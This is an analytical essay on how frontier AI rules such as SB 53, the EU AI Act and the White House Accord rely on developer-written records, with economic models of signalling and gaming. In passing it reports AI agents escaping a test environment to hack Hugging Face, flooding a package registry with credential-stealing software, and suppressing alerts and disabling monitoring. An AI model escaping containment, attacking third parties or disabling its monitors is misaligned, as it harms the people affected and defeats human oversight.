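# Legible evidence and actual safety: which firms does AI regulation favour?

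## What do AI safety rules ask developers to show?

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws and voluntary commitments that apply to companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies, usually called frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The first rules written for them took effect in 2025 and 2026. Most of these rules rely on documents in which a developer records which dangers it tests for, what precautions it takes and what has gone wrong, for officials or the public to read. Neither the American nor the European rules require a developer to get a licence before training or releasing a model. How well the rules work therefore depends largely on whether the documents match what developers do, and on whether the firms that write good documents are also the firms that prevent harm.

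California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) imposes a typical duty on large frontier developers. Each must publish a safety framework that describes the dangers the developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set thresholds. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists some of the topics the framework must cover, including catastrophic risk assessment, dealings with third parties and the protection of model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model, which a thief could copy). The developer chooses its own commitments, which the statute makes binding, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

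Officials who read such a framework can see which dangers the company has considered and which promises they can hold it to. They cannot see whether staff ran the tests with care, or whether a manager facing a launch date would honour the threshold. Two developers could publish nearly identical frameworks even if one put ten times as much effort into testing. Officials can find a missing chapter in an afternoon, but they need access to the developer's staff, model and logs to find a careless test.

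Legible evidence is evidence that an outsider can read, compare and file without deep knowledge of the firm or its technology. A record is any document or score, such as a safety framework, that a firm produces to show a regulator, customer or investor that it is safe. Actual safety is how unlikely the firm's systems and practices are to cause serious harm, whatever its records contain.

### The rules as they stand in December 2026

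Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), a rough measure of the model's scale. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year face stricter rules, including the framework duty. They must address four kinds of risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; autonomous cyberattacks; serious crimes that AI systems commit on their own; and AI systems that evade human control. Normally every quarter, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

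*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an evidence dilemma in which governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore leaves it to developers, who hold most of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Both arguments depend on checking what developers disclose, and SB 53 provides for little of it.

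The clearest case is its incident rules, which require a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Institute for Law & AI points out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* and the accompanying recommendations that three of the four categories of incident require physical harm to have happened already. Theft of model weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury. The fourth category, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, counts only if the behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which few developers could judge with confidence.

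In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Institute for Law & AI puts the number of agents (copies of a model acting on their own) at roughly 1,200, of which 700 took part in the attack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed it publicly anyway. California's executive order N-9-26 has since directed a state agency to recommend amendments, including a wider definition of a reportable incident.

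When an incident does qualify, the developer must give the state only the date, the reason it qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and a statement of whether it involved internal use. The quarterly summaries cover only the assessments the developer has chosen to carry out, so companies that assess their risks more thoroughly have more to disclose. The Institute for Law & AI observes that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing its internal risks less thoroughly.

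New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In January 2026, Kodama and Chen found it very similar to SB 53, except that it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents (72 hours) and requires more detailed frameworks.

Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and that developers will have to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The law firm Latham & Watkins, which dates the signature to 7 July, finds no equivalent requirement in California or New York. The audit duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later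 ones. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure and whistleblower protection provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements on 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three state laws as a national standard in practice because the leading developers operate nationwide.

Sources differ on what the Illinois auditor will examine. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes independent safety audits of frontier models, but Levi and colleagues and Latham & Watkins both describe a compliance audit. A compliance auditor compares a firm's conduct with the statute and the firm's own framework, so a developer that had promised little in its framework could pass easily.

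The European Union's AI Act applies more widely than California's law because its computing threshold is a tenth as high. It covers companies that have used 10^25 operations or more to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, grants a waiver. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined and must demonstrate compliance another way. Signatories agree to bring in independent external evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Signatories also agree to give evaluators adequate access, with a recommended minimum of twenty business days. They must report serious incidents within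 two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

These duties date from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the Commission has since been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. No American state has given its regulator comparable powers over frontier models. Martino Lena still doubts that access will be enough. The Code specifies the stages at which a developer must disclose information but lets the developer decide what is relevant, so a company "can meet requirements while disclosing little". Her example is a test of dangerous capabilities in which the model refuses to answer. OpenAI counted such refusals as successes, which risks overstating a model's abilities in order to avoid missing them. Preferring that error is defensible,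 but nothing in the published record shows that OpenAI chose it over the alternative.

In Europe, it is unclear what counts as a serious incident that developers must report. The Act's definition was written with finished AI systems in mind, and its reference to harm to "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission says in guidelines that serious cybersecurity breaches also count, but the guidelines do not bind the courts. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. It did not report an episode in May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of them built to steal users' credentials. It also has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The regulator still depends on documents that the developer decides to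 write, even though incidents look like the strongest evidence available because they have actually happened.

The main federal instrument in the United States is a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI), which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls on models, an internal team to check that the controls operate, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee them all. It creates no legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding.

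The Accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed to form their internal teams, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to hold a board committee review by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies will choose them. Independent verification in the strict sense means checking by someone whose access, findings and pay the checked firm does not control, so an auditor paid by the firm fails at least the condition on pay.

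A separate executive order of June 2026 invites government testing of leading models for national security risks, according to the Associated Press' *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* (2026). The signed order gives officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its developer shares it with any other trusted partner, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days.

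The table sorts the main duties and powers by the kind of evidence each one yields.

| Kind of evidence | Rule | Duty or power | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records the firm writes | SB 53 (California) | Published safety framework; summaries of internal-use risk assessments | In force |
| | RAISE Act (New York) | A more detailed framework | From 1 January 2027 |
| | Illinois Act | Disclosures to the state; safety framework | From 1 January 2027; framework from 1 January 2028 |
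| | EU AI Act and Code | Documentation of risks, tests and precautions | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| | White House Accord | Timetable for controls; minimum internal standards | Voluntary; due 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Checks by outsiders | Illinois Act | Annual compliance audit | From 1 January 2028 |
| | EU Code | External evaluators for new frontier models, with exceptions | Voluntary Code, which the Commission uses in enforcing the Act |
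| | White House Accord | External auditor | Voluntary; hiring due by 31 December 2026 |
| Tests by the regulator | EU AI Act | Commission may run its own evaluations | Available since 2 August 2026 |
| | US executive order, June 2026 | Up to 30 days of early government access | By invitation |
| Outcomes | SB 53 | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | In force; amendments under study |
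| | RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| | Illinois Act | Reports of significant safety incidents | Act takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| | EU AI Act and Code | Incident reports within 2 to 15 days | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

### Which powers have officials used?

The most forceful checking so far has come from general law. California's Department of Justice opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued OpenAI on 16 November. The office's summary of the case, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed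 to protect the public. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state claims public nuisance and deceptive safety promises, and asks the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. The claims Boone describes do not include a breach of SB 53. OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

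SB 53 has led to at least one public dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group claimed OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". The European powers are four months old, and it is not publicly clear whether the AI Office has run its own evaluation yet. Hungary has proposed stationing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. The first Illinois audits are more than a year away.

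Employees can also report dangers outside the official record. SB 53 protects California employees responsible for risk assessment who tell the Attorney General, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to act about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process. An employee may know that a test was perfunctory even though no reader of the test report could tell. How much employees reveal depends on how many are willing to come forward.

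### Documentation skill and its effects

Documentation skill is a firm's ability to improve its records without improving its safety. A firm can do this without lying, for example by employing good lawyers and clear writers, or by knowing from experience which headings a reviewer looks for. A rule is documentation-based if firms satisfy it mainly by producing, publishing or filing records. Such a rule rewards documentation skill as well as any real safety the records reflect.

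The reward can have a selection effect, changing which firms operate, grow or escape scrutiny, and an incentive effect, changing how a firm divides its effort. Suppose a government department buys only from developers whose frameworks score well with its reviewers. There is a selection effect if, of two developers, the developer that writes more fluently wins the contract and expands, and an incentive effect if the loser then moves ten engineers from testing models to writing reports. This shift may end in proxy compliance, where a firm meets the visible requirement while doing less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

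Either effect can occur without the other. If all developers were equally good at paperwork, a rule would not wrongly favour any of them, but it could still draw them all away from safety work. The firm best at paperwork could still win a contract even if no firm moved engineers from safety work to paperwork.

Long before anyone regulated AI, the political scientist James C. Scott gave "legibility" its current meaning in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), which argues that governments simplify what they govern so that distant officials can count it. His opening example is scientific forestry in Germany. From the late eighteenth century, foresters replaced mixed woodland with even rows of a single species, which made the timber easy to measure and the yield easy to predict. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones did worse, partly because the foresters had cleared away undergrowth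 and soil life that they did not measure.

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, describes a related process in British institutions, where auditing spread in the 1980s and 1990s. Auditors could seldom judge the work of a hospital or a university directly, so they examined its systems for controlling that work, and organisations learned to build systems that would pass. The external auditor in the White House Accord assesses whether a company's controls are working. That assessment could become the kind of exercise Power describes or a serious inspection, depending largely on what the auditor gets to see.

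The sociologist Lauren Edelman examined the legal side in her article *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) and her book *Working Law* (2016). American civil rights statutes banned discrimination at work without specifying what employers had to do. Employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Some of these changed how employers treated people, but others were largely symbolic. In Edelman's account, judges gradually came to accept the existence of these structures as evidence of fair treatment, so employers ended up shaping the law meant to govern them. SB 53 gives developers a similar role from the start, because they write the commitments that the state enforces.

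Evidence from inside AI companies fits these accounts loosely. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners, most based on interviews. They found that companies had increasingly adopted toolkits, guidelines, documentation and policies, but the people expected to use them often lacked training, organisational support and tools suited to their products. They urge regulators to put "substantive accountability over procedural compliance". However, the review covers fairness, privacy and accessibility as well as safety, and only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments. It is evidence that paperwork and support grew unevenly, but not of how often paperwork crowded out safety work.

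### How rules select firms without a licence

A regulator that issues licences selects firms openly. The frontier rules issue none, so any selection has to come by less direct routes.

Cost is the simplest reason the rules may favour larger companies. Writing a framework, paying an auditor and staffing an incident desk may cost much the same whether a company earns $600 million a year or $60 billion. A bill of $12 million (an invented figure) would be 2% of the smaller company's revenue and 0.02% of the larger's. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to add monitoring during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity, to a law it had lobbied against the year before. Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a seller of AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that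 such requirements could form a "moat" against newer competitors but might also be necessary. OpenAI had raised the problem of cost in a 2025 letter to Newsom: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot".

The $500 million threshold weakens this effect, since smaller companies need neither California's framework nor the Illinois audit. The effect is probably strongest for companies just above the threshold. It also favours size rather than skill at documentation, although large companies tend to have bigger compliance departments.

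Buyers and investors can also select firms. A hospital that wants an AI model cannot test it for dangerous capabilities, so it is likely to rely on published reports, audit certificates and reputation. The US Department of Defense showed how much power a large buyer has in March 2026, when it excluded Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had refused to let the department use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. An appeals court upheld the exclusion, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The dispute was about contract terms, not safety records, but a customer of that size could also demand an audit certificate. A company without one would lose that customer's business but could still sell to everyone else.

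Records can also bring legal protection. By signing the EU Code, a developer gains what Martino Lena calls a presumption of compliance with the relevant parts of the AI Act. Some American proposals would go further and shield developers from lawsuits if a licensed private verifier had certified them. But records can also create legal risk under SB 53, which fines large developers for breaking their own frameworks. A company that commits to a precise test at a precise threshold takes on a risk that it could avoid with vaguer language. Developers therefore benefit from skilful drafting in both cases, whether or not their testing is also skilful.

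The last route is through how regulators direct their attention. The Commission's guidelines, quoted by Kodama and Chen, warn that developers outside the Code may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will understand less about how they comply. Signatories can expect "increased trust". This is a reasonable way for an office with limited staff to work if the companies that sign also tend to be safe. If they are mainly good at producing documents, the office will spend its time on companies that are worse at documentation and leave the riskier ones alone.

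A company can also attract scrutiny by being open. According to Boone, the California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own report that its internal agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and its own research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A developer that had looked less closely, or published less, would have given the state less evidence. The Institute for Law & AI suggests easing this problem with a version of the protection that aviation gives to people who report incidents. Regulators would treat companies that report everything as acting in good faith, and would monitor them rather than punish them. Companies would then risk less by being candid, but the protection would not help regulators find out what less open companies had left unreported, which would require outside investigation.

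## When does judging firms by their records pick the wrong firms?

A regulator who reads records without checking them can still favour the safer firms, provided that good records cost safer firms less to produce. Michael Spence worked out this condition for employers and job applicants in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, an employer cannot tell how productive applicants are before hiring them but can see how much education they have. Less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers 2. A unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5, and it teaches neither anything useful.

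Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Reaching the cutoff therefore raises a worker's pay by 1. It costs a less productive worker y*, so these workers don't reach it if y* is above 1. It costs a more productive worker half as much, so they do if y* is below 2. Any cutoff between 1 and 2 separates the two groups perfectly, and the employer's later experience of their work confirms the rule. Raising the cutoff from 1.1 to 1.9 makes the more productive workers spend more without improving the sorting.

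The same reasoning can apply to AI developers and their test reports. A developer that has already run careful tests can write them up in a few days, while one that hasn't must either run them or invent the results and risk exposure. If the difference in burden is large enough, a regulator can demand a level of detail that only careful developers find worth supplying.

Spence calls the link between cost and quality a "critical assumption", and without it employers cannot use the signal to tell applicants apart. Even with the link, the signal can still fail. If education came only in blocks of one or three units, three units would cost the better workers too much and one unit would not set them apart. A rule that checks only whether a firm has filed a document is similarly coarse.

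Spence also found stable outcomes in which everyone meets a requirement that conveys nothing about them. Suppose half the applicants are of each kind, and the employer pays 1.5, the average, to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone without. Both kinds then get the 0.4 units, because they would lose more in pay by going without than they would save on education. The employer therefore can't tell them apart. Safety frameworks could turn into such a requirement if every large developer publishes one and their contents become interchangeable.

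AI writing tools make that outcome more likely. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari 2026) models applicants who can buy AI help with a written application. The help saves weaker applicants more effort, so over some range a weak applicant with AI can improve a letter with less effort than a strong applicant writing unaided. A strong applicant then needs a much better letter to stand out, and if that takes more effort than recognition is worth, both kinds submit the same thing. Vaccari cites two 2025 studies, by Galdin and Silbert and by Cui and colleagues, which found that written applications had become less informative.

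In Vaccari's model, evidence that AI cannot easily replace, such as a supervised work trial, can again distinguish stronger applicants from weaker ones. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is probably a test run by outsiders. But in some cases in the model, more checking leaves the employer knowing less, because the company selling the AI help responds by serving weaker applicants instead of stronger ones. That result depends on the seller setting prices strategically, so it may not apply to developers that build their own tools.

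### Two reasons for a good record

Spence's applicants differ in only one respect, so a higher signal has only one possible explanation. Firms differ in at least two, safety and documentation skill, so a better record could reflect either. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses the general case. People in its model have a "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and a "gaming ability", which determines how easily they can push their visible action higher. For AI developers, the natural action corresponds to the record a firm's actual safety would produce without embellishment, and gaming ability corresponds to documentation skill.

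A simple version of the model appears in Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. Call a firm's safety η (eta) and its documentation skill γ (gamma). A regulator gives each firm some amount of trust, perhaps in the form of fewer inspections, and each extra unit of record earns β units of trust. A firm can inflate its record by an amount b at a cost of b²/(2mγ), where m measures how easily anyone can manipulate the record. The firm keeps inflating until the next bit of polish costs as much as it earns, which happens at b = mβγ. Its record is therefore

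x = η + kγ, where k = mβ.

The number k rises with the reward for a good record and with the ease of manipulation. If two equally safe firms have documentation skills of 1 and 3, their records differ by 1 when k is 0.5 and by 4 when k is 2, although neither firm's safety has changed. If safety and documentation skill are unrelated and vary equally across firms, safety accounts for 80% of the variation in records when k is 0.5 and 20% when k is 2. A larger reward for a good record therefore makes records reflect documentation skill more and safety less.

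Judging firms by their records can pick the wrong firms when some are better at documentation than others. If all were equally good at it, each would inflate its record by the same amount, and a regulator could subtract that amount. AI writing tools might help by narrowing the gap in skill, although they also make records easier to manipulate. Even if firms were equally skilled, a regulator could not use a checklist to rank them once most had reached the maximum score.

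In *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019), Ian Ball gives examples from outside AI. Hospitals have admitted healthier patients to improve their scorecards, and law schools have hired their own graduates to rise in the rankings. An economist at Moody's warned in 2017 that American credit scores might no longer mean what they used to, because borrowers were working so hard to raise them.

Frankel and Kartik's 2019 paper adds that showing a record to more people can make it less useful to those who already had it. California's officials might learn a lot from safety frameworks that only they read. If hospitals, insurers and investors began choosing developers by the same frameworks, developers would have more reason to make them look good, and the state would learn less from them.

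### Approving the top half

Suppose safety and documentation skill each follow a bell curve across firms, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. A regulator approves the half of the firms with the best records. If the regulator could see safety directly, approved firms would be about 0.80 standard deviations safer than average. They would be only average in safety if it chose firms at random.

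| k | Correlation between safety and documentation skill | Average safety of approved firms | Average documentation skill of approved firms | Approved firms that are less safe than the typical firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 15% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 35% |
| 2 | +0.6 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 20% |
| 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.69 | −0.10 | 17% |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.10 | 0.69 | 54% |

With no correlation, raising k from 0.5 to 2 swaps the two averages. The regulator then selects mainly for documentation instead of safety, as it intended, though the approved firms are still safer than the rejected ones. A positive correlation restores most of the lost safety, because firms that document well also tend to be safe. In the last row, the regulator would do slightly better by choosing firms at random.

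Whether the correlation is positive or negative depends on why some firms have better records. Frankel and Kartik suggest that pupils with good test preparation also tend to have had good schooling, which makes the correlation positive. Sellers who buy fake reviews may also put less care into their products, which makes it negative. Both are plausible for AI developers. A rich company can afford both good lawyers and good safety researchers, while a company in a hurry may hire lawyers instead of safety researchers.

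The last row of the table comes about because safety affects the record in two ways. It raises the record directly, and it may lower the record indirectly if safer firms tend to be worse at documentation. Their combined effect is the covariance of records and safety, which is positive when the two tend to rise together:

Cov(x, η) = σ_η² + kρσ_ησ_γ.

Here σ_η and σ_γ are the standard deviations of safety and documentation skill, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between them. Approved firms are less safe than average when this sum is negative, which happens when

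ρ < −σ_η/(kσ_γ).

This is a demanding condition. A firm that is one unit safer than another gains one unit of record directly, so selection reverses only if its weaker documentation lowers its record by more than that on average. If the two traits vary equally, the correlation between them would have to be below −1 when k is 1, which is impossible, below −0.5 when k is 2, and below −0.25 when k is 4. Safer firms therefore have to be clearly worse at documentation, and the stakes have to be high enough for documentation to drive most of the differences between records. Frankel and Kartik's 2020 slides on the later paper mention the possibility of a reversal under rules that put a large weight on records.

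### Would the regulator notice?

A regulator that could measure safety afterwards would soon move out of the last row. Suppose m is 2 and the correlation is −0.6. Before firms had a reason to inflate their records, each extra unit of record went with one extra unit of safety, so the regulator sets the weight β at 1. Firms respond, k becomes 2, and the approved firms are now less safe than average. In the new data, better records would go with slightly worse safety. If the regulator keeps adjusting the weight until it matches the data that result from it, the weight settles at 0.5. k is then 1, and the approved half are 0.36 standard deviations safer than average.

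Frankel and Kartik call the weight a rule puts on records a fixed point when it equals the slope relating safety to records. If that weight is positive, better records go with greater safety. Better records can go with lower safety only if the rule rewards records more than the slope justifies. That could happen if a legislature fixed the reward in advance or officials relied on data from before the rule existed.

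Judging firms by their records could also pick the wrong ones if officials never found out how safe the firms were. In Spence's model, the employer learns how productive workers are some time after hiring them, and this corrects its mistaken beliefs about the applicants it hires. Such learning from outcomes is the strongest protection against reversal in these models. A regulator trying to prevent catastrophes gets far less feedback, since a reckless developer may go years without causing one. With only a handful of frontier developers, regulators also can't estimate a correlation reliably.

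### Goodhart's law

Economists often discuss failures of this kind as examples of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Neither version distinguishes a record that has become less useful from one that has become harmful.

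El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak and a strong form of Goodhart's law in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Pushing the measure further does nothing for the real goal under the weak form and harms it under the strong form. They prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the gap between the measure and the goal, meaning how often that gap takes extreme values. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to cases where the gap and the goal are related, as they are when safer firms are worse at documentation. It defines the strong form by how the expected value of the goal changes as selection on the measure becomes stricter.

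In the example, k is 2 and the gap is the inflated part of the record. Suppose the regulator approves only the top tenth of firms instead of the top half. If safety and documentation skill are uncorrelated, the average safety of approved firms rises from 0.36 to 0.78, so a stricter standard helps even though records mostly reflect documentation skill. With a correlation of −0.6, average safety falls from −0.10 to −0.22, which is the strong form. The first result assumes that documentation skill follows a bell curve, so extreme skill is very rare. If a few firms were extraordinarily good at documentation, they could fill the top of the ranking regardless of their safety, and a stricter standard might stop helping or do harm.

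Regulators can raise the reward for a good record or the standard a record must meet. A higher reward makes firms inflate their records more, which weakens the link between records and safety when safety and skill are unrelated or positively correlated. If k stays the same, a higher standard only changes which existing records pass. In practice, a higher standard may also change how hard firms try, so the two effects are difficult to separate.

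### The case for relying on records less

The reward for a record affects how informative it is, so a regulator can learn more by promising to reward it less. Frankel and Kartik show that the best weight is lower than any positive fixed point. If m and both standard deviations are 1 and there is no correlation, a regulator who starts with a weight of 1 and keeps re-estimating will move to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and settle near 0.68. The best weight is about 0.59.

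Frankel and Kartik measure error as the average squared difference between the trust a firm receives and the trust its safety deserves. At the fixed point of 0.68, the error is 0.318, all of it because inflation makes the records less informative. At 0.59 firms inflate less, and the error from inflation falls to 0.258. The regulator then underuses the records, which adds 0.031 and brings the total to 0.289. A small move down from the fixed point adds almost no error from underusing the records and removes noticeably more by making them more informative.

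The overall improvement here is about 9%. Keeping the original weight of 1 would be a much larger mistake, because it gives an error of 1.0, no better than ignoring records and treating every firm alike. With no correlation, the best weight is always at least about 79% of the fixed point, however easy manipulation becomes, so the model does not support ignoring records. Setting the weight below the fixed point can help far more when safer firms are much worse at documentation. Frankel and Kartik describe an extreme case, with a correlation close to −1, in which the fixed point is almost useless and the best weight almost perfect.

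An official will find it hard to keep the weight on records at 0.59, because once firms have responded to that weight, their records justify a weight of 0.74. An official who keeps to 0.59 will seem to be ignoring good evidence, and a firm with an excellent record will have a fair complaint. But if firms expect the official to raise the weight, they will inflate their records from the start. The official therefore has to be bound in advance, perhaps by a statute that limits how far a good record can reduce inspections.

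If a single buyer such as a hospital discounts developers' records, it will choose its own supplier less accurately, and it buys too little to change how developers write. For this reason, Frankel and Kartik expect a competitive market to settle at the fixed point. A regulator or a large government buyer can influence how firms behave, so it has more to gain from committing itself.

Ball considers a way to make the commitment easier. An intermediary, such as a credit bureau, combines several pieces of evidence into one score, and the decision-maker sees only the score. The intermediary can decide in advance how much each piece counts, and the decision-maker can then use the score as fully as it likes. Frankel and Kartik similarly argue that evidence that is hard to manipulate should count for relatively more. Their example is the length of a borrower's credit history, which is harder to manipulate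 than the share of available credit the borrower is currently using.

Spence distinguished signals, which people can change, from indices, which they cannot, and he counted a past service record as an index. A developer's history of incidents resembles an index in that nobody can undo a break-in, but the regulator sees a report of the incident, and the developer has some control over that report.

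Combining several requirements creates a separate difficulty, even if no firm has any documentation skill. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, study a regulator who can observe how an AI product behaves but not how it works inside. The provider pays an entry fee and receives a licence whose value depends on test results, so a provider that expects poor results will not recover the fee and stays out. They prove that a scheme like this can keep out every non-compliant provider and retain every compliant one only if every mixture of non-compliant products is also non-compliant. (There is also a technical condition about borderline cases.)

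Checklists usually fail this test. Suppose a rule requires more than 60% on both a cybersecurity test and a biosecurity test. One model scores 90% and 50%, and another scores 50% and 90%, so both fail. A provider that sends half of its users' questions to each model averages 70% on both tests and passes, without improving either model. The regulator could set a rule strict enough to exclude such mixtures, but that rule would also exclude a provider whose single model scores 70% on both.

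### What the model leaves out

Frankel and Kartik consider only rules in which trust rises in a straight line with the record. They chose these rules partly for simplicity, and acknowledge that more complicated ones can typically do better. Real approvals often have a pass mark, which gives firms just below it a strong reason to polish their records and firms far above it almost none. The worked example leaves out this difference because it holds k the same for all firms.

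The model also takes each firm's safety as given, so it covers a rule's selection effect but not its incentive effect.

A regulator may also value documentation skill itself, for example because firms that write clearly are easier to supervise. Frankel and Kartik calculate how much this would matter when documentation skill and safety are unrelated. With m equal to 1, the regulator should still reward records less than the fixed point suggests, as long as documentation skill counts for less than about 38% of what it wants and safety for the rest. Above that share, it should reward them more.

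The model's most important omission is that writing a record may itself improve safety. In the model, every hour spent on the record is pure gaming. In a real company, a manager who has to write down what would stop a launch may discover that nobody has decided, and staff who have to report a test may run it more carefully. Frankel and Kartik accept that their advice could reverse if the decision-maker values the extra effort for its own sake. A regulator would then have to weigh better conduct against less informative records, and the balance would depend on how much of the extra effort went into testing rather than writing.

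## Why might a firm meet the documentation standard and stop there?

A documentation-based rule can create incentives that reduce safety even if every firm is equally good at paperwork. Economists usually study this problem as one between an employer and a worker. The standard account, Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), uses the example of a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect creative thinking and good writing, which the test didn't measure.

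A reward can make people work harder and also change how they divide their attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when two tasks compete for a worker's time, a stronger reward for the task the employer can measure draws effort away from the other. The harder the other task is to measure, the less the employer should reward the measurable one.

The same trade-off can arise in an AI company. Suppose a developer does an amount d of documentation and an amount s of safety work, at a total cost of d²/2 + s²/2 + cds. The number c is positive if the tasks compete, for example because the same engineers do both. Each unit of documentation earns the developer a, and each unit of safety work earns it 1, perhaps because it fears accidents. It does more of each task until the next unit costs as much as it earns, so

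s = (1 − ca)/(1 − c²).

If c is 0.5, raising the reward for documentation from 1 to 1.5 doubles documentation, from 0.67 to 1.33, and halves safety work, from 0.67 to 0.33. If c is −0.5, each task makes the other easier, and the same increase raises safety work from 2 to 2.33. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore find that employers should reward the measured task more strongly when it makes the unmeasured one easier.

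One rule can require some documents that help engineers do their work and others that mostly don't. A test plan written in advance probably makes the test easier to run well, and engineers can use a detailed incident log to find faults. A polished summary for the regulator takes up their time and is of little use to them afterwards.

Sometimes it is best not to reward the measured task at all. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a builder's punctuality is easy to measure but attention to detail is not. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and each hour spent on one task leaves an hour less for the other, a bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to neglect detail entirely. A fixed fee works better if the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus. A regulator can't count on similar willingness from developers if it doubts that they would do enough safety work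 unprompted.

### Evidence from nursing homes

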